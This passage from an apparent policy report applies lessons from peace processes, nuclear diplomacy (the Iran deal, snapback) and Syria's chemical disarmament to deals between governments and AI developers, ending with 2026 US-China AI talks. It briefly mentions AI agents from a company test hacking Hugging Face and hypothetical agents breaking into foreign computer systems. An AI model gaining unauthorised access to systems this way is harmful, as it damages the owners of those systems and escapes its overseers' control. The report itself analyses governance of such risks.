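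The two explanations are hard to separate for greedy spoilers, whose goals by definition change with costs and risks. UNITA's return to talks after its defeats in 1993 fits that definition and Greenhill and Major's argument equally well. Only the category of total spoiler implies a distinct prediction, that no change in costs will produce a settlement. The Khmer Rouge never joined the Cambodian peace, but it was also losing its backers, so its decline doesn't prove that it could not be bargained with.

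Stedman is also inconsistent about UNITA. He classes it as greedy, yet he describes its leader, Savimbi, as seeing the conflict in all-or-nothing terms and believing he had a right to rule all of Angola, which sounds like a total spoiler. He counts a case as a success if the spoiler became weaker relative to its opponents, a criterion that fits the Khmer Rouge better than RENAMO, which gained money and recognition. He accepts that five cases are few and that classifying leaders by type raises questions about how much personality matters compared with situation.

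Even if types are real, governments may not be able to recognise them in advance. Many people who knew Mozambique well doubted that RENAMO's aims were limited. In Rwanda, UN and American officials treated President Habyarimana as the obstacle to the 1993 peace accords and threatened to withdraw peacekeepers. He gave in and agreed in April 1994 to install a shared government. But he didn't control the Hutu extremists, who saw the threat as a sign of weak international commitment. He was assassinated the night he agreed, and the extremists began a genocide.

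A staged deal can help identify a party's type, but only if a party with total aims would find the first stage hard to accept. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer has limited aims and a 40% chance that it will never accept real constraints. The government pays for an easy first step, such as publishing a safety policy. A developer with limited aims would take this step 90% of the time, and one that will never accept real constraints would take it 70% of the time, just to get the money. If the developer takes the step, the chance that its aims are limited rises only from 60% to 66%.

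Now suppose that the first step is for a developer to give inspectors lasting access to its models, and that one that rejects all constraints would agree to this only 20% of the time. If the developer agrees, the chance that its aims are limited rises to 87%. UNITA's part in Angola's transition was more like the easy step, because it joined the process but kept its army together. Its cooperation before the election therefore revealed little about what it would do if it lost.

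### Agreements that leave a party out

If a party can't be bargained with, the others have to decide whether to go ahead without it. Several scholars of civil war had argued that mediators should include every armed group, because those left out could disrupt peace among the rest. Nilsson (2008) disagreed in *Partial Peace*. She argued that when a government and a rebel group sign an agreement, they know who is missing and usually expect that group to keep fighting, so its attacks shouldn't make them abandon the agreement.

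Nilsson tested this on 82 peace agreements in 40 internal conflicts between 1989 and 2004. She counted peace as broken if fighting between the government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year. One measure covered only fighting between signatories, while another also covered groups outside the agreement. She then repeated the analysis for 84 pairs, each made up of a government and one rebel group. Like Verdier, she used a Cox model, and she controlled for factors such as the intensity of the war and the presence of peacekeepers.

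In wars with several rebel groups, leaving one or more out of the peace agreement raised the overall risk of renewed fighting by 84%. The extra fighting seems to have come from the excluded groups, which had twice the signatories' risk of returning to war. Nilsson found no significant increase in fighting among the signatories, even when an excluded group was still at war with the government. In Colombia, peace between the government and the EPL, a rebel group, held from 1991 until 2004, while two larger groups that had not signed kept fighting.

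These results do not prove that outsiders have no effect on signatories. Fighting resumed only 33 times among pairs that had signed, so Nilsson's estimate is imprecise: the risk of renewed fighting between signatories when an outsider keeps fighting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.7 times the risk when none does. She also studied only signed agreements, and where an outsider was so dangerous that peace looked hopeless, the others may never have signed one.

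By analogy, an AI forum can probably go ahead without a holdout and keep its members' commitments, as long as they expected the holdout to stay outside when they joined. The departure of a major member would be more dangerous, because the others might have agreed to the rules only because they assumed it would follow them too.

Getting members to keep their promises to one another solves only part of the problem, because a single developer could cause harm far outside its own country. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from one company's test. By contrast, a rebel group left out of a settlement can usually do harm only where it has fighters.

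Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a global accident if they ignore a safety rule and a 0.1% chance if they follow it. If all ten ignore it, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 18%. That falls to 2.9% if nine comply and to 1% if all ten do. An agreement without the tenth developer therefore removes most of the risk, but that developer accounts for about two-thirds of what remains. A direct deal with it would reduce the risk more than further improvements by the other nine.

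The example assumes that the holdout's risk stays the same. If the members' caution lets the holdout take their customers and engineers, it may become larger and more dangerous, and members may start to ask for weaker rules. Rebel groups that make peace don't usually lose business to those that keep fighting, so Nilsson's findings may be too optimistic a guide to how AI developers would respond.

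### Domestic coalitions in undecided states

Some states have not decided whether to accept a common rule. In *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation*, Solingen (1995) calls such states "fence sitters", a term she applies to countries that had not fully committed to nuclear restraint, including India, Israel and Pakistan outside the NPT and Iran and Iraq inside it. She argues that their choices depend heavily on which domestic coalition is in power.

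A "liberalizing" coalition wants foreign trade, loans and investment. Giving up nuclear ambitions improves its standing with lenders and trading partners and weakens large state agencies that obstruct economic reform. A "nationalizing" coalition unites groups threatened by open markets, such as protected state industries and nationalist or religious movements. It can use a nuclear programme as a symbol of independence and rally supporters against foreign pressure.

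In the three decades Solingen reviewed, no undecided state endorsed a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone under a nationalist coalition, and only liberalising coalitions made effective commitments to give up the nuclear option. Argentina and Brazil made theirs in the early 1990s, while cutting back the state's role in the economy. In July 1991, under a prime minister who favoured free markets, Pakistan expressed interest in joining the NPT without India if the United States restored aid. India's 1998 tests also fit the argument, because the Bharatiya Janata Party led the government at the time, and Solingen had described its platform as combining economic nationalism with a call to deploy nuclear weapons.

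Solingen calls this a pattern, not an infallible rule, and some of her cases have other explanations. She attributes restraint in South Korea and Taiwan to coalitions that depended on foreign trade, while Verdier credits American threats and protection. Both could be right, since a threat to cut off trade or fuel is most effective against a government that needs them. Coalitions that want open markets can still resist rules on weapons, human rights or the environment.

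Her argument affects how inducements should be designed. Broad sanctions can strengthen the leaders they target, as she thinks they did in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein shifted the hardship onto the Kurds and other opponents. She suggests that freezing the bank accounts of Haiti's unlawful rulers and their business supporters might have worked better than further impoverishing the population. Foreign lenders can also harm their own allies, because the reforms they demand may cause unemployment and food riots that turn voters against a liberalising government.

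A government approaching an undecided state about AI would therefore need to know who in that state would gain from an agreement. Companies that want foreign chips and customers might support one, while agencies whose budgets depend on technological independence might oppose it. The state's position could also change with its government. Stedman similarly argues that rebel movements can change type when they change leaders, unless their followers are the ones refusing to compromise.

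### Questions to ask before making an offer

A government can use this evidence to decide what to offer a non-compliant party. It makes sense to test first whether the party is unable to comply, because help is often cheap and the government learns something if the party refuses it. The government should ask the questions again if the party changes its leaders or finds a new supplier.

1. Is the party able to comply? If it isn't, it will usually report its failures, meet the obligations it has the means to meet and improve when it gets help. If it is able but unwilling, it will tend to refuse help or raise a new objection once the first is resolved.
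2. Are its demands limited, and can the forum's members accept them? A party with limited aims makes much the same demands throughout and does more as they are met, so inducements can work. If each concession brings a new demand, the government should set a limit and attach penalties to it, partly because other parties may copy the tactic.
3. Does it respond to costs? A party that returns to talks after losing money, territory or supporters can still be bargained with. If heavy losses make no difference, the members should go ahead without it and put their effort into protecting themselves.
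4. Can it get the same benefits elsewhere? Independent income or a rival supplier makes both offers and threats less effective. The government then needs to win over the party's other backers, as the UN did with China and Thailand in Cambodia.
5. Who inside it would gain from a deal? Signs of a potential ally include a ministry, business group or senior executive that argues for an agreement in public and has influence over budgets. If the only supporters are weak, a public offer from abroad may discredit them.

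## How private talks are turned into commitments a forum can enforce

A government that has found a party worth bargaining with must still turn their private understanding into commitments that other states can check and enforce. The talks often begin in a back channel, hidden from the public and usually from some of the forum's members. Secrecy lets officials depart from their public positions, but, as Wanis-St. John notes in *An Assessment of Back Channel Diplomacy*, it also means that little of what they say is binding.

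The nuclear negotiations with Iran ran from a secret meeting in Oman in 2012 to the return of UN sanctions in 2025. Iran belonged to the NPT but had built enrichment plants without telling inspectors, and from 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that it stop enriching uranium. China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States negotiated with Iran as a group, with little success. Any deal reached in secret would eventually have to satisfy these six powers, the Security Council and the IAEA, whose inspectors would check it.

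### Opening in secret

Two American officials met Iranians in Muscat, Oman, in July 2012. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a more senior team there in March 2013. The two countries had not had diplomatic relations since 1980, and politicians in both would have attacked any direct contact.

Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, argues that leaders use secret talks to manage four uncertainties:

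- what it will cost them to start, since meeting an enemy can look like recognising it or dropping a demand;
- what the opponents of a deal will do;
- what the other side really wants, and which of its demands it would trade away;
- whether the talks will succeed, since a public failure damages the leaders who authorised them.

Secret talks also involve fewer people. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, notes that in a large delegation almost any concession hurts a group represented at the table. With two or three people on each side, negotiators can rank their interests and exchange concessions, and they can usually withdraw an offer if the other side isn't interested.

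Pruitt cites Jan Egeland, a Norwegian official who helped arrange the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization near Oslo in 1993. Egeland thought that delegates at the public talks in Washington spent nearly all their time blaming one another, while those in Norway spent at least 90% of their time negotiating. He had an obvious interest in making the Oslo talks look good, but they produced an agreement within months, while the Washington talks produced none in two years.

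The most obvious danger to a private channel is exposure. In 1993 a journalist revealed a channel between British intelligence and Martin McGuinness, a leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Fein, which then had to close. The wider peace process survived because other intermediaries were still carrying messages. Pruitt (2015) found two main channels in each of three ethnic conflicts that ended through negotiation. Each channel made the other more credible and could replace it if it failed. Because all three negotiations succeeded, the study can't show whether failed ones had fewer channels.

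A party can also use secret talks to gain time. Iran kept installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, during the first year of contact with the United States. The talks were not slowing the programme, although this didn't prove bad faith, because Iran had promised nothing yet. A government in the United States' position needs to decide in advance how long it will talk without getting anything it can check.

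### Finding someone who can decide

The first meeting in Muscat achieved little. At a later meeting in March 2013, the Americans indicated they could accept some enrichment in Iran under strict limits and close inspection. Only the president could authorise that offer, because it departed from the Security Council's demand that Iran stop enriching altogether.

Iran's foreign ministry handled the secret channel, while a separate security council handled the public nuclear talks. After Hassan Rouhani became president in August 2013, he gave the foreign ministry the public talks as well, and the same Iranian officials then negotiated in both. The two governments drafted most of an interim deal in the following three months.

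Wanis-St. John found that all the Israeli and Palestinian back-channel negotiators between 1993 and 2000 were closer to their leaders than the official delegates were, and had more freedom to bargain. The PLO sent officials to all twelve meetings of the Oslo talks. Israel sent two professors to the first five, which made the contact easy to deny, and replaced them with officials once an agreement looked possible. Israel also asked President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt to check that the PLO's representative was reflecting the views of its chairman, Yasser Arafat.

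A negotiator with the leader's full confidence may still lack the support of the people who must carry out the deal. The Israeli army had no part in the Oslo talks. According to the Palestinian negotiator Hassan Asfour, its commanders therefore took a harder line in the next round, which dealt with withdrawal from Gaza and Jericho. This lack of support often becomes clear only after the leaders have announced an agreement, when an agency reopens points that seemed settled.

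The United States had a similar problem over Iran. President Obama could suspend many sanctions himself, but he did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could reimpose them. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the agreement, two fewer than needed. The deal survived, but the vote showed Iran and the other powers how much its future depended on who won the next presidential election.

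### Telling the partners

Obama told Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, about the secret talks with Iran at the end of September 2013. American officials then began to inform the other negotiating powers. By then the United States and Iran had been in contact for more than a year.

The problem with telling the other governments late about the private talks became clear in Geneva in early November, when foreign ministers arrived to complete an interim deal. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly objected that the draft was too weak on a reactor under construction at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, and on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20%. The meeting ended without an agreement. Two weeks later, all seven governments accepted a text with tighter limits on Arak.

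This failure did fairly little harm because France could still change the draft and the delay was short. If the United States had signed first and informed France later, France would have had to choose between accepting terms it disliked and rejecting a finished agreement. Israel had no seat in the talks and could not amend the text. Netanyahu called the interim deal a "historic mistake" and took his case to the US Congress.

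The Oslo talks bypassed people on the negotiators' own side. Israel had refused to let the PLO join the Washington talks, so the Palestinian delegates there came from the West Bank and Gaza and were not formally PLO members. Most Palestinian leaders in those territories wanted a full Israeli withdrawal and opposed a step-by-step deal. In Norway, the PLO's exiled leaders accepted such a deal.

The resulting Declaration of Principles postponed the issues of refugees, Jerusalem, Israeli settlements, borders and the status of a Palestinian state. Pruitt thinks delegates from the West Bank would have been more likely to make the negotiators face the question of settlements. He admits the talks would then have been harder and might have failed, but he thinks an agreement that resolved the question would have been more likely to last.

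Israel and the PLO continued to rely on secret talks afterwards. Five of the six major agreements they negotiated in the next two years involved both secret and open channels. The secret talks produced new ideas, such as joint security patrols, but what the negotiators agreed did not always reach the large working groups that had to settle the details. Opposition grew on both sides, and the Israeli negotiator Uri Savir later said that secrecy had made it impossible to prepare the public properly. *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, summarises Wanis-St. John's conclusion that secret talks bring early breakthroughs but then diminishing returns when leaders use them too often.

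Violence by groups outside the talks also contributed to the collapse, as did the assassination of Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, by an Israeli opponent of the deal. It is hard to know how much a more open process would have helped, since opponents of the deal could have stopped an open negotiation sooner.

### Whether to reveal a violation

A government in direct talks may know things about the other party's conduct that the forum does not. Members can't punish a violation they haven't heard about, but Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that revealing a violation can sometimes weaken the common rules.

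They describe two ways this can happen. Other members may conclude that cheating is more common, and less shameful, than they had thought. Or a neighbour may learn that it faces a direct threat and break the rules to defend itself. Kaplow's finding that NPT members respond to the treaty's recent record of violations fits the first.

Their model has an enforcer, a possible violator A and another member B. The enforcer can see whether A has broken the rules, but B can't. B would rather follow the rules if A follows them, and break them otherwise. The payoffs below are invented, but they meet the model's conditions.

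| B's choice | B's payoff if A complies | B's payoff if A violates |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 5 |
| Violate | 8 | 7 |

If x is the probability that A has cheated, B expects 10 − 5x from complying and 8 − x from violating, so it complies as long as x is at most one half. The enforcer will reveal a violation if exposure and punishment would make A stop, because B then has no reason to react. But if A will continue regardless, revealing the violation leads B to violate too. The enforcer then does better to say nothing, as long as B still thinks A has probably complied.

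Suppose A complies in 60 of 100 cases, cheats but stops when exposed in 20, and cheats and refuses to stop in the other 20. An enforcer that follows the model hides only the last 20. B then hears nothing in 80 cases, and A has cheated in only a quarter of them, so B continues to comply.

Now suppose that A cheats and refuses to stop in 55 cases out of 100 and complies in the other 45. If B expects the enforcer to hide every violation it can't reverse, B never hears of a violation and always thinks there is a 55% chance that A has cheated. B will therefore break the rules every time, including in the 45 cases where A did nothing wrong. A monitor that reported everything would have reassured B in those 45 cases. Carnegie and Carson recognise that members who know an enforcer sometimes hides violations have less reason to be reassured when it reports none.

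They used declassified documents to compare the model with what the United States did about 13 secret nuclear programmes. American officials disclosed eight of the programmes and hid what they knew about the other five: those of Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and Iraq before 1990. In all five cases, officials thought that the country developing the weapons would not give in and that other states might respond by seeking weapons themselves.

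The Israeli case was a secret direct deal with a holdout. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. That September, President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would not test or announce its weapons and the United States would not press it to join the NPT. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger wrote that public knowledge of the weapons would be "almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials feared that disclosure would lead Arab states to seek Soviet nuclear protection and other countries to refuse to sign the NPT, which was only a year old.

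All 13 cases fit the theory, although Carnegie and Carson accept that there were other reasons to protect Pakistan. They had to infer what American officials expected from documents, which show what officials feared rather than what would have happened after disclosure. Concealment also had a drawback. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how far Iraq's hidden programme had advanced, and governments gave the IAEA greater powers. Carnegie and Carson think American concealment may have been one reason for this change.

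In their study, "disclosure" includes telling a few governments in confidence. When the United States learned in 1975 that South Korea was seeking a bomb, it quietly consulted the countries that might sell it equipment, and officials briefed journalists anonymously. A government that makes a direct deal can likewise tell the forum members that must help enforce the deal before it tells the public. Concealing a violation from those members is much more damaging than concealing it from the public, because they may later have to punish the party for breaking a deal whose starting point they never knew.

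### Moving the deal into the larger group

Iran and all six powers agreed to the interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, in November 2013, although two governments had drafted much of it. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5%, dilute or convert its 20% stock and let inspectors visit its enrichment plants daily. In return it received limited relief from sanctions, including $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue in instalments. The governments twice extended the deal while they negotiated a final one.

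Secret talks between the United States and Iran that began in 2012 led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran and six world powers concluded in July 2015. Iran agreed to cap its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg for 15 years, enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, and cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. Six days after the deal was concluded, the UN Security Council unanimously endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which also set out how UN sanctions would end and how they could return.

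Pruitt thinks negotiators should use back channels to explore a settlement, then reach the final agreement in open talks that include as many important groups as possible. In Northern Ireland, nine years of secret contacts helped bring most of the armed groups and parties into open talks, which produced the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. The parties then campaigned for the agreement in a referendum and won. The Oslo negotiators, by contrast, reached their agreement entirely in secret, in ten months.

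The two conflicts differed in so many other ways that they can't prove the process made the difference. The Iran nuclear agreement (JCPOA) complicates the argument, because seven governments completed it in acknowledged talks and it still collapsed. However, Pruitt's broad coalition has to include sceptics within each side, and the JCPOA never had much support among US Republicans, so even a deal backed by every government in a forum can depend on one election.

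Statistical evidence on combining different kinds of diplomacy is of limited help here. *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) covers official mediators, such as states and international organisations, and unofficial ones, such as private individuals and charities. Official mediation tended to be the most effective, which Böhmelt attributes to greater leverage and resources, though official and unofficial efforts together could be more effective than either alone. His method accounts for the fact that mediated conflicts are unlikely to be a random sample.

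Böhmelt's "tracks" are different kinds of mediator, whereas direct talks and a forum are usually both official. Oman's role between Iran and the United States would count as official mediation in his terms. The closest match to his combined tracks is the early part of the Oslo talks, when professors represented Israel informally. His results somewhat support using unofficial go-betweens alongside governments, but they can't show whether a bilateral deal helps a multilateral body.

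*Disaggregating Mediations* (2011) argues that adding mediators helps up to a point and then makes mediation less effective, and that mediators with a history of mutual distrust do worse. The article is about third parties rather than forum members, but a large and quarrelsome forum could have similar trouble completing a deal that two governments had begun.

Syria's chemical disarmament moved into the multilateral system in less than two weeks. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to strike Syrian forces. The American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a disarmament framework in Geneva on 14 September. That day, Syria submitted its documents to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans these weapons.

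On 27 September 2013 the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted a timetable for destroying Syria's arsenal. The Security Council endorsed it that night in Resolution 2118. The United States and Russia backed opposing sides in the war but agreed on this one subject. The treaty already set out what a member must declare and destroy, so they mainly had to shorten its deadlines.

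### Inspection by the common body

Most of the sanctions relief could not begin until the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed its main nuclear steps. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and removed the core of the Arak reactor. The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that the main steps were complete, and the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted or suspended sanctions the same day.

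The agreement also dealt with disputes over access. If Iran refused inspectors access to an undeclared site, a commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union could decide the matter by five votes out of eight. The whole process could take no more than 24 days. The United States, the three European governments and the EU could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China, but the United States could not win on its own.

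The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, although it slightly exceeded the heavy water limit twice in 2016. Its reports also showed when Iran later exceeded the 300 kg limit (July 2019), began enriching to 20% (January 2021) and reached 60% (April 2021). Uranium for weapons is usually enriched to about 90%.

Inspection started to fail when Iran withdrew access. In February 2021 it stopped applying the wider inspection rules it had accepted under the agreement, and in 2022 it removed surveillance cameras. The inspectors could still measure enriched uranium at declared plants, but they could no longer say with confidence how many centrifuges Iran had made. The loss of access was a clear warning, though it didn't prove that Iran was hiding anything.

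In Syria, inspectors worked during a civil war to deal with a declared arsenal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of it left the country in June 2014, and an American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea. Companies and governments in several countries destroyed the rest, and the OPCW announced in January 2016 that the whole declared stockpile was gone.

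Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW specialists began questioning it in 2014, after finding traces of undeclared agents and discrepancies in the amounts. Syria amended the declaration many times, but 19 of the 26 issues the specialists had raised were still open in early 2025. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the chemical programme, several times as many as Syria had declared.

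Destroying 1,300 tonnes was still a large gain, especially since armed groups might otherwise have captured some of the chemicals during the war. But the tonnage measured only Syria's compliance with its own declaration. An AI developer could similarly give a common testing body every model on its list but leave an internal model off the list. Inspectors would need information from outside the company, such as records of chip purchases and electricity use, to check whether the list was complete.

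### When a party breaks the deal

The United States committed the first decisive breach of the Iran agreement. President Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying with its nuclear limits, and he brought back American sanctions later that year. He argued that the limits expired too soon and did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region.

The other powers stayed in the deal, but they could not replace what Iran had lost. American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran, so most large European firms left. France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a payment company, INSTEX, which handled very little trade before it closed in 2023. Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal and then began to exceed them in stages.

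Resolution 2231 had an unusual remedy called snapback. A participant in the agreement could notify the Security Council of serious non-compliance, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback it could veto the resolution to keep the old ones lifted. Russia and China therefore could not stop sanctions on Iran from returning on their own.

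Only a current participant could use the rule. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, two years after leaving. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that it no longer had the right, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. If only the United States had held the right to trigger penalties, its departure would have removed the penalties too.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Their right to do so was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October. They offered a delay if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they were not satisfied with its response. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief. The UN sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

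The mechanism worked as its designers intended, ten years after they wrote it, but it did not bring Iran back into compliance. Israel and the United States had attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June, during a period of direct US-Iran talks, and Iran had suspended cooperation with inspectors. Shortly before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement on resuming inspections in September 2025, but Iran declared it void two months later.

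The sanctions exist in UN law, but Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, said that the three European governments had no right to trigger snapback and that Moscow and Beijing would not recognise the result. At the time of the NPT review in May 2026, during a new war, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. The original limits and the inspections that had checked them were no longer in force, and the restored sanctions gave Iran no agreed route back to compliance.

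Syria's deal had the opposite weakness. Under Resolution 2118, the Security Council would impose measures if Syria failed to comply, but this required another vote. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN-OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible and found that the sarin was probably made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. In February of that year, Russia, with China's support, had already vetoed sanctions over earlier chemical attacks. Later that year, Russia blocked an extension of the investigation.

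The OPCW's members had other options because Syria had joined their treaty. In 2018 they voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself, a decision no single state could veto. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one in Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The penalty was mild for killing civilians, and the attacks had largely stopped by then for other reasons, but the members had established responsibility and Russia could not prevent it.

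### Terms that make a deal last

The benefits should come in stages, as the oil revenue did under the interim deal with Iran, so that neither side has to trust the other with everything at once. The United States could withhold an instalment if inspectors reported a problem, and Iran could stop diluting its uranium if an instalment did not arrive.

In an invented example, a government offers an AI developer chips worth 12 in return for four rounds of testing, each of which costs the developer 2. If the developer has to complete all four rounds before receiving any chips, it could lose 8 if the government breaks its promise. If the government delivers all the chips first, it could lose 12. If it instead delivers chips worth 3 after each successful round, the developer risks only 2 at a time, and the government hands over chips only for testing that has already been done.

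Even when a deal is split into stages, the developer has less reason to comply near the end. It gains a net 1 from each of the four rounds, so at the start it would lose 4 if caught breaking the rules. After two rounds it would lose only 2. If it could gain 2.5 by breaking the rules, it would have a reason to comply at first and cheat later. To reduce this risk, the government could hold back some of the benefit until the end, or offer something the developer always needs, such as yearly access to computing power.

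Benefits and obligations should also be about equally easy to reverse. Ukraine gave up warheads that it could not get back in return for promises that Russia later broke. Iran was less exposed because it could build more centrifuges and enrich more uranium. But this took years, while the United States could restore sanctions in months. A developer should not have to hand over a permanent copy of its most valuable model in return for chips that the government can stop supplying at any time. It could instead let inspectors test the model on its own premises.

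The party should join the common rules early in the deal. Syria submitted its documents to join the Chemical Weapons Convention before it had destroyed any weapons, and its obligations under the treaty continued after relations between the United States and Russia broke down. They also applied to the new Syrian government, which promised in 2025 to cooperate with the OPCW. Iran was already in the NPT, but many of its extra commitments under the nuclear deal were temporary, and it had agreed to apply the wider inspection rules only provisionally. When the deal collapsed, Iran could drop those commitments without leaving the NPT.

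Inspection by the forum's own body helps members that were not in the direct talks judge the result. It also reduces the temptation to hide an awkward violation. The appendix to Carnegie and Carson compares a state that can choose whether to reveal a violation with an international body that can't hide one. Real inspectors have some discretion, and they often depend on intelligence from member states, which can still decide what to pass on. Even so, inspection by the forum makes it harder for one government to control what all the members hear.

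The terms for reversal are the hardest to design. Syria could be punished for breaking its deal only if Russia allowed it, while Iran's deal depended on the United States continuing to provide the benefits. A forum should therefore not let any single state block a penalty or end the whole deal.

Suppose five governments supply the benefits and each has a 20% chance of leaving during the deal, independently of the others. A deal that requires all five to stay has a 33% chance of surviving, compared with 94% for one that can continue with any three. The governments could use the same rule for penalties, so that three votes out of five would be enough to stop the next delivery after inspectors reported a breach.

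This works only if the remaining governments can replace what a departing one supplied. Three European governments and the EU wanted to keep the Iran agreement, but they could not make their companies ignore American sanctions. If nearly all the advanced chips in an AI deal came from one country, a voting rule would give little protection against that country's withdrawal. The other members could hold some chips or computing time in reserve, and the developer could refuse to take any irreversible step until they had done so.

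## Direct talks between governments on advanced AI

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. The US government calls them the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Both governments announced the talks openly, unlike the early American contacts with Iran, but so far a forum would have much less to enforce than in Iran's case. By late November 2026 the two governments had promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but neither had accepted a limit on what it could build.

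### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In 2024 China's Xi Jinping and the US president, Joe Biden, agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two governments would set up a "protocol", partly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

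Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, held the first exchange during trade talks in New York in September. China's commerce ministry called it a dialogue within the existing trade consultation mechanism, CCTV News reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The officials discussing AI safety are therefore also negotiating tariffs. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

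Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same wording the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American choice of words, without adopting the term itself.

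In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

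Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the incident channel. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

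The third account came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is unclear because AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "any military decisions" and then "major military actions", which would cover far less. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the talks included this understanding.

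That day, the leaders and Vladimir Putin also issued a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). So a general reluctance to sign things probably doesn't explain the lack of a text on military AI.

These accounts don't describe a formal session of the new dialogue in Shenzhen or any exchange of testing methods. The leaders could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump has said that Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

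### An incident channel without a threshold

| Subject | What officials have announced | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments agreed in September to set one up | A start date, a list of reportable incidents and the information to share |
| Testing practice | Bessent expects an exchange of methods | Chinese confirmation, a programme and any results |
| Military decisions | Bessent reports an oral understanding | A text, a definition of "major" and a way to check |
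| "Joint guardrails" | Trump says he and Xi agreed to create them | Any content |
| Developing and releasing models | Nothing | Limits of any kind, and inspection |

The incident channel is the most advanced of these, but the White House gave no start date. It also has not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

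Specialists interviewed by VOA before the Shenzhen summit expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

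The choice of which incidents to report matters because each government will also draw conclusions from the other's silence. Suppose that in one year, agents developed in each country break into 20 foreign computer systems, and that two of each country's 20 break-ins cause serious harm. If the United States reports every break-in and China reports only the harmful ones, the United States will send 20 alerts and receive two. American officials might conclude that China had hidden 18 incidents, even though both governments had followed their own rules.

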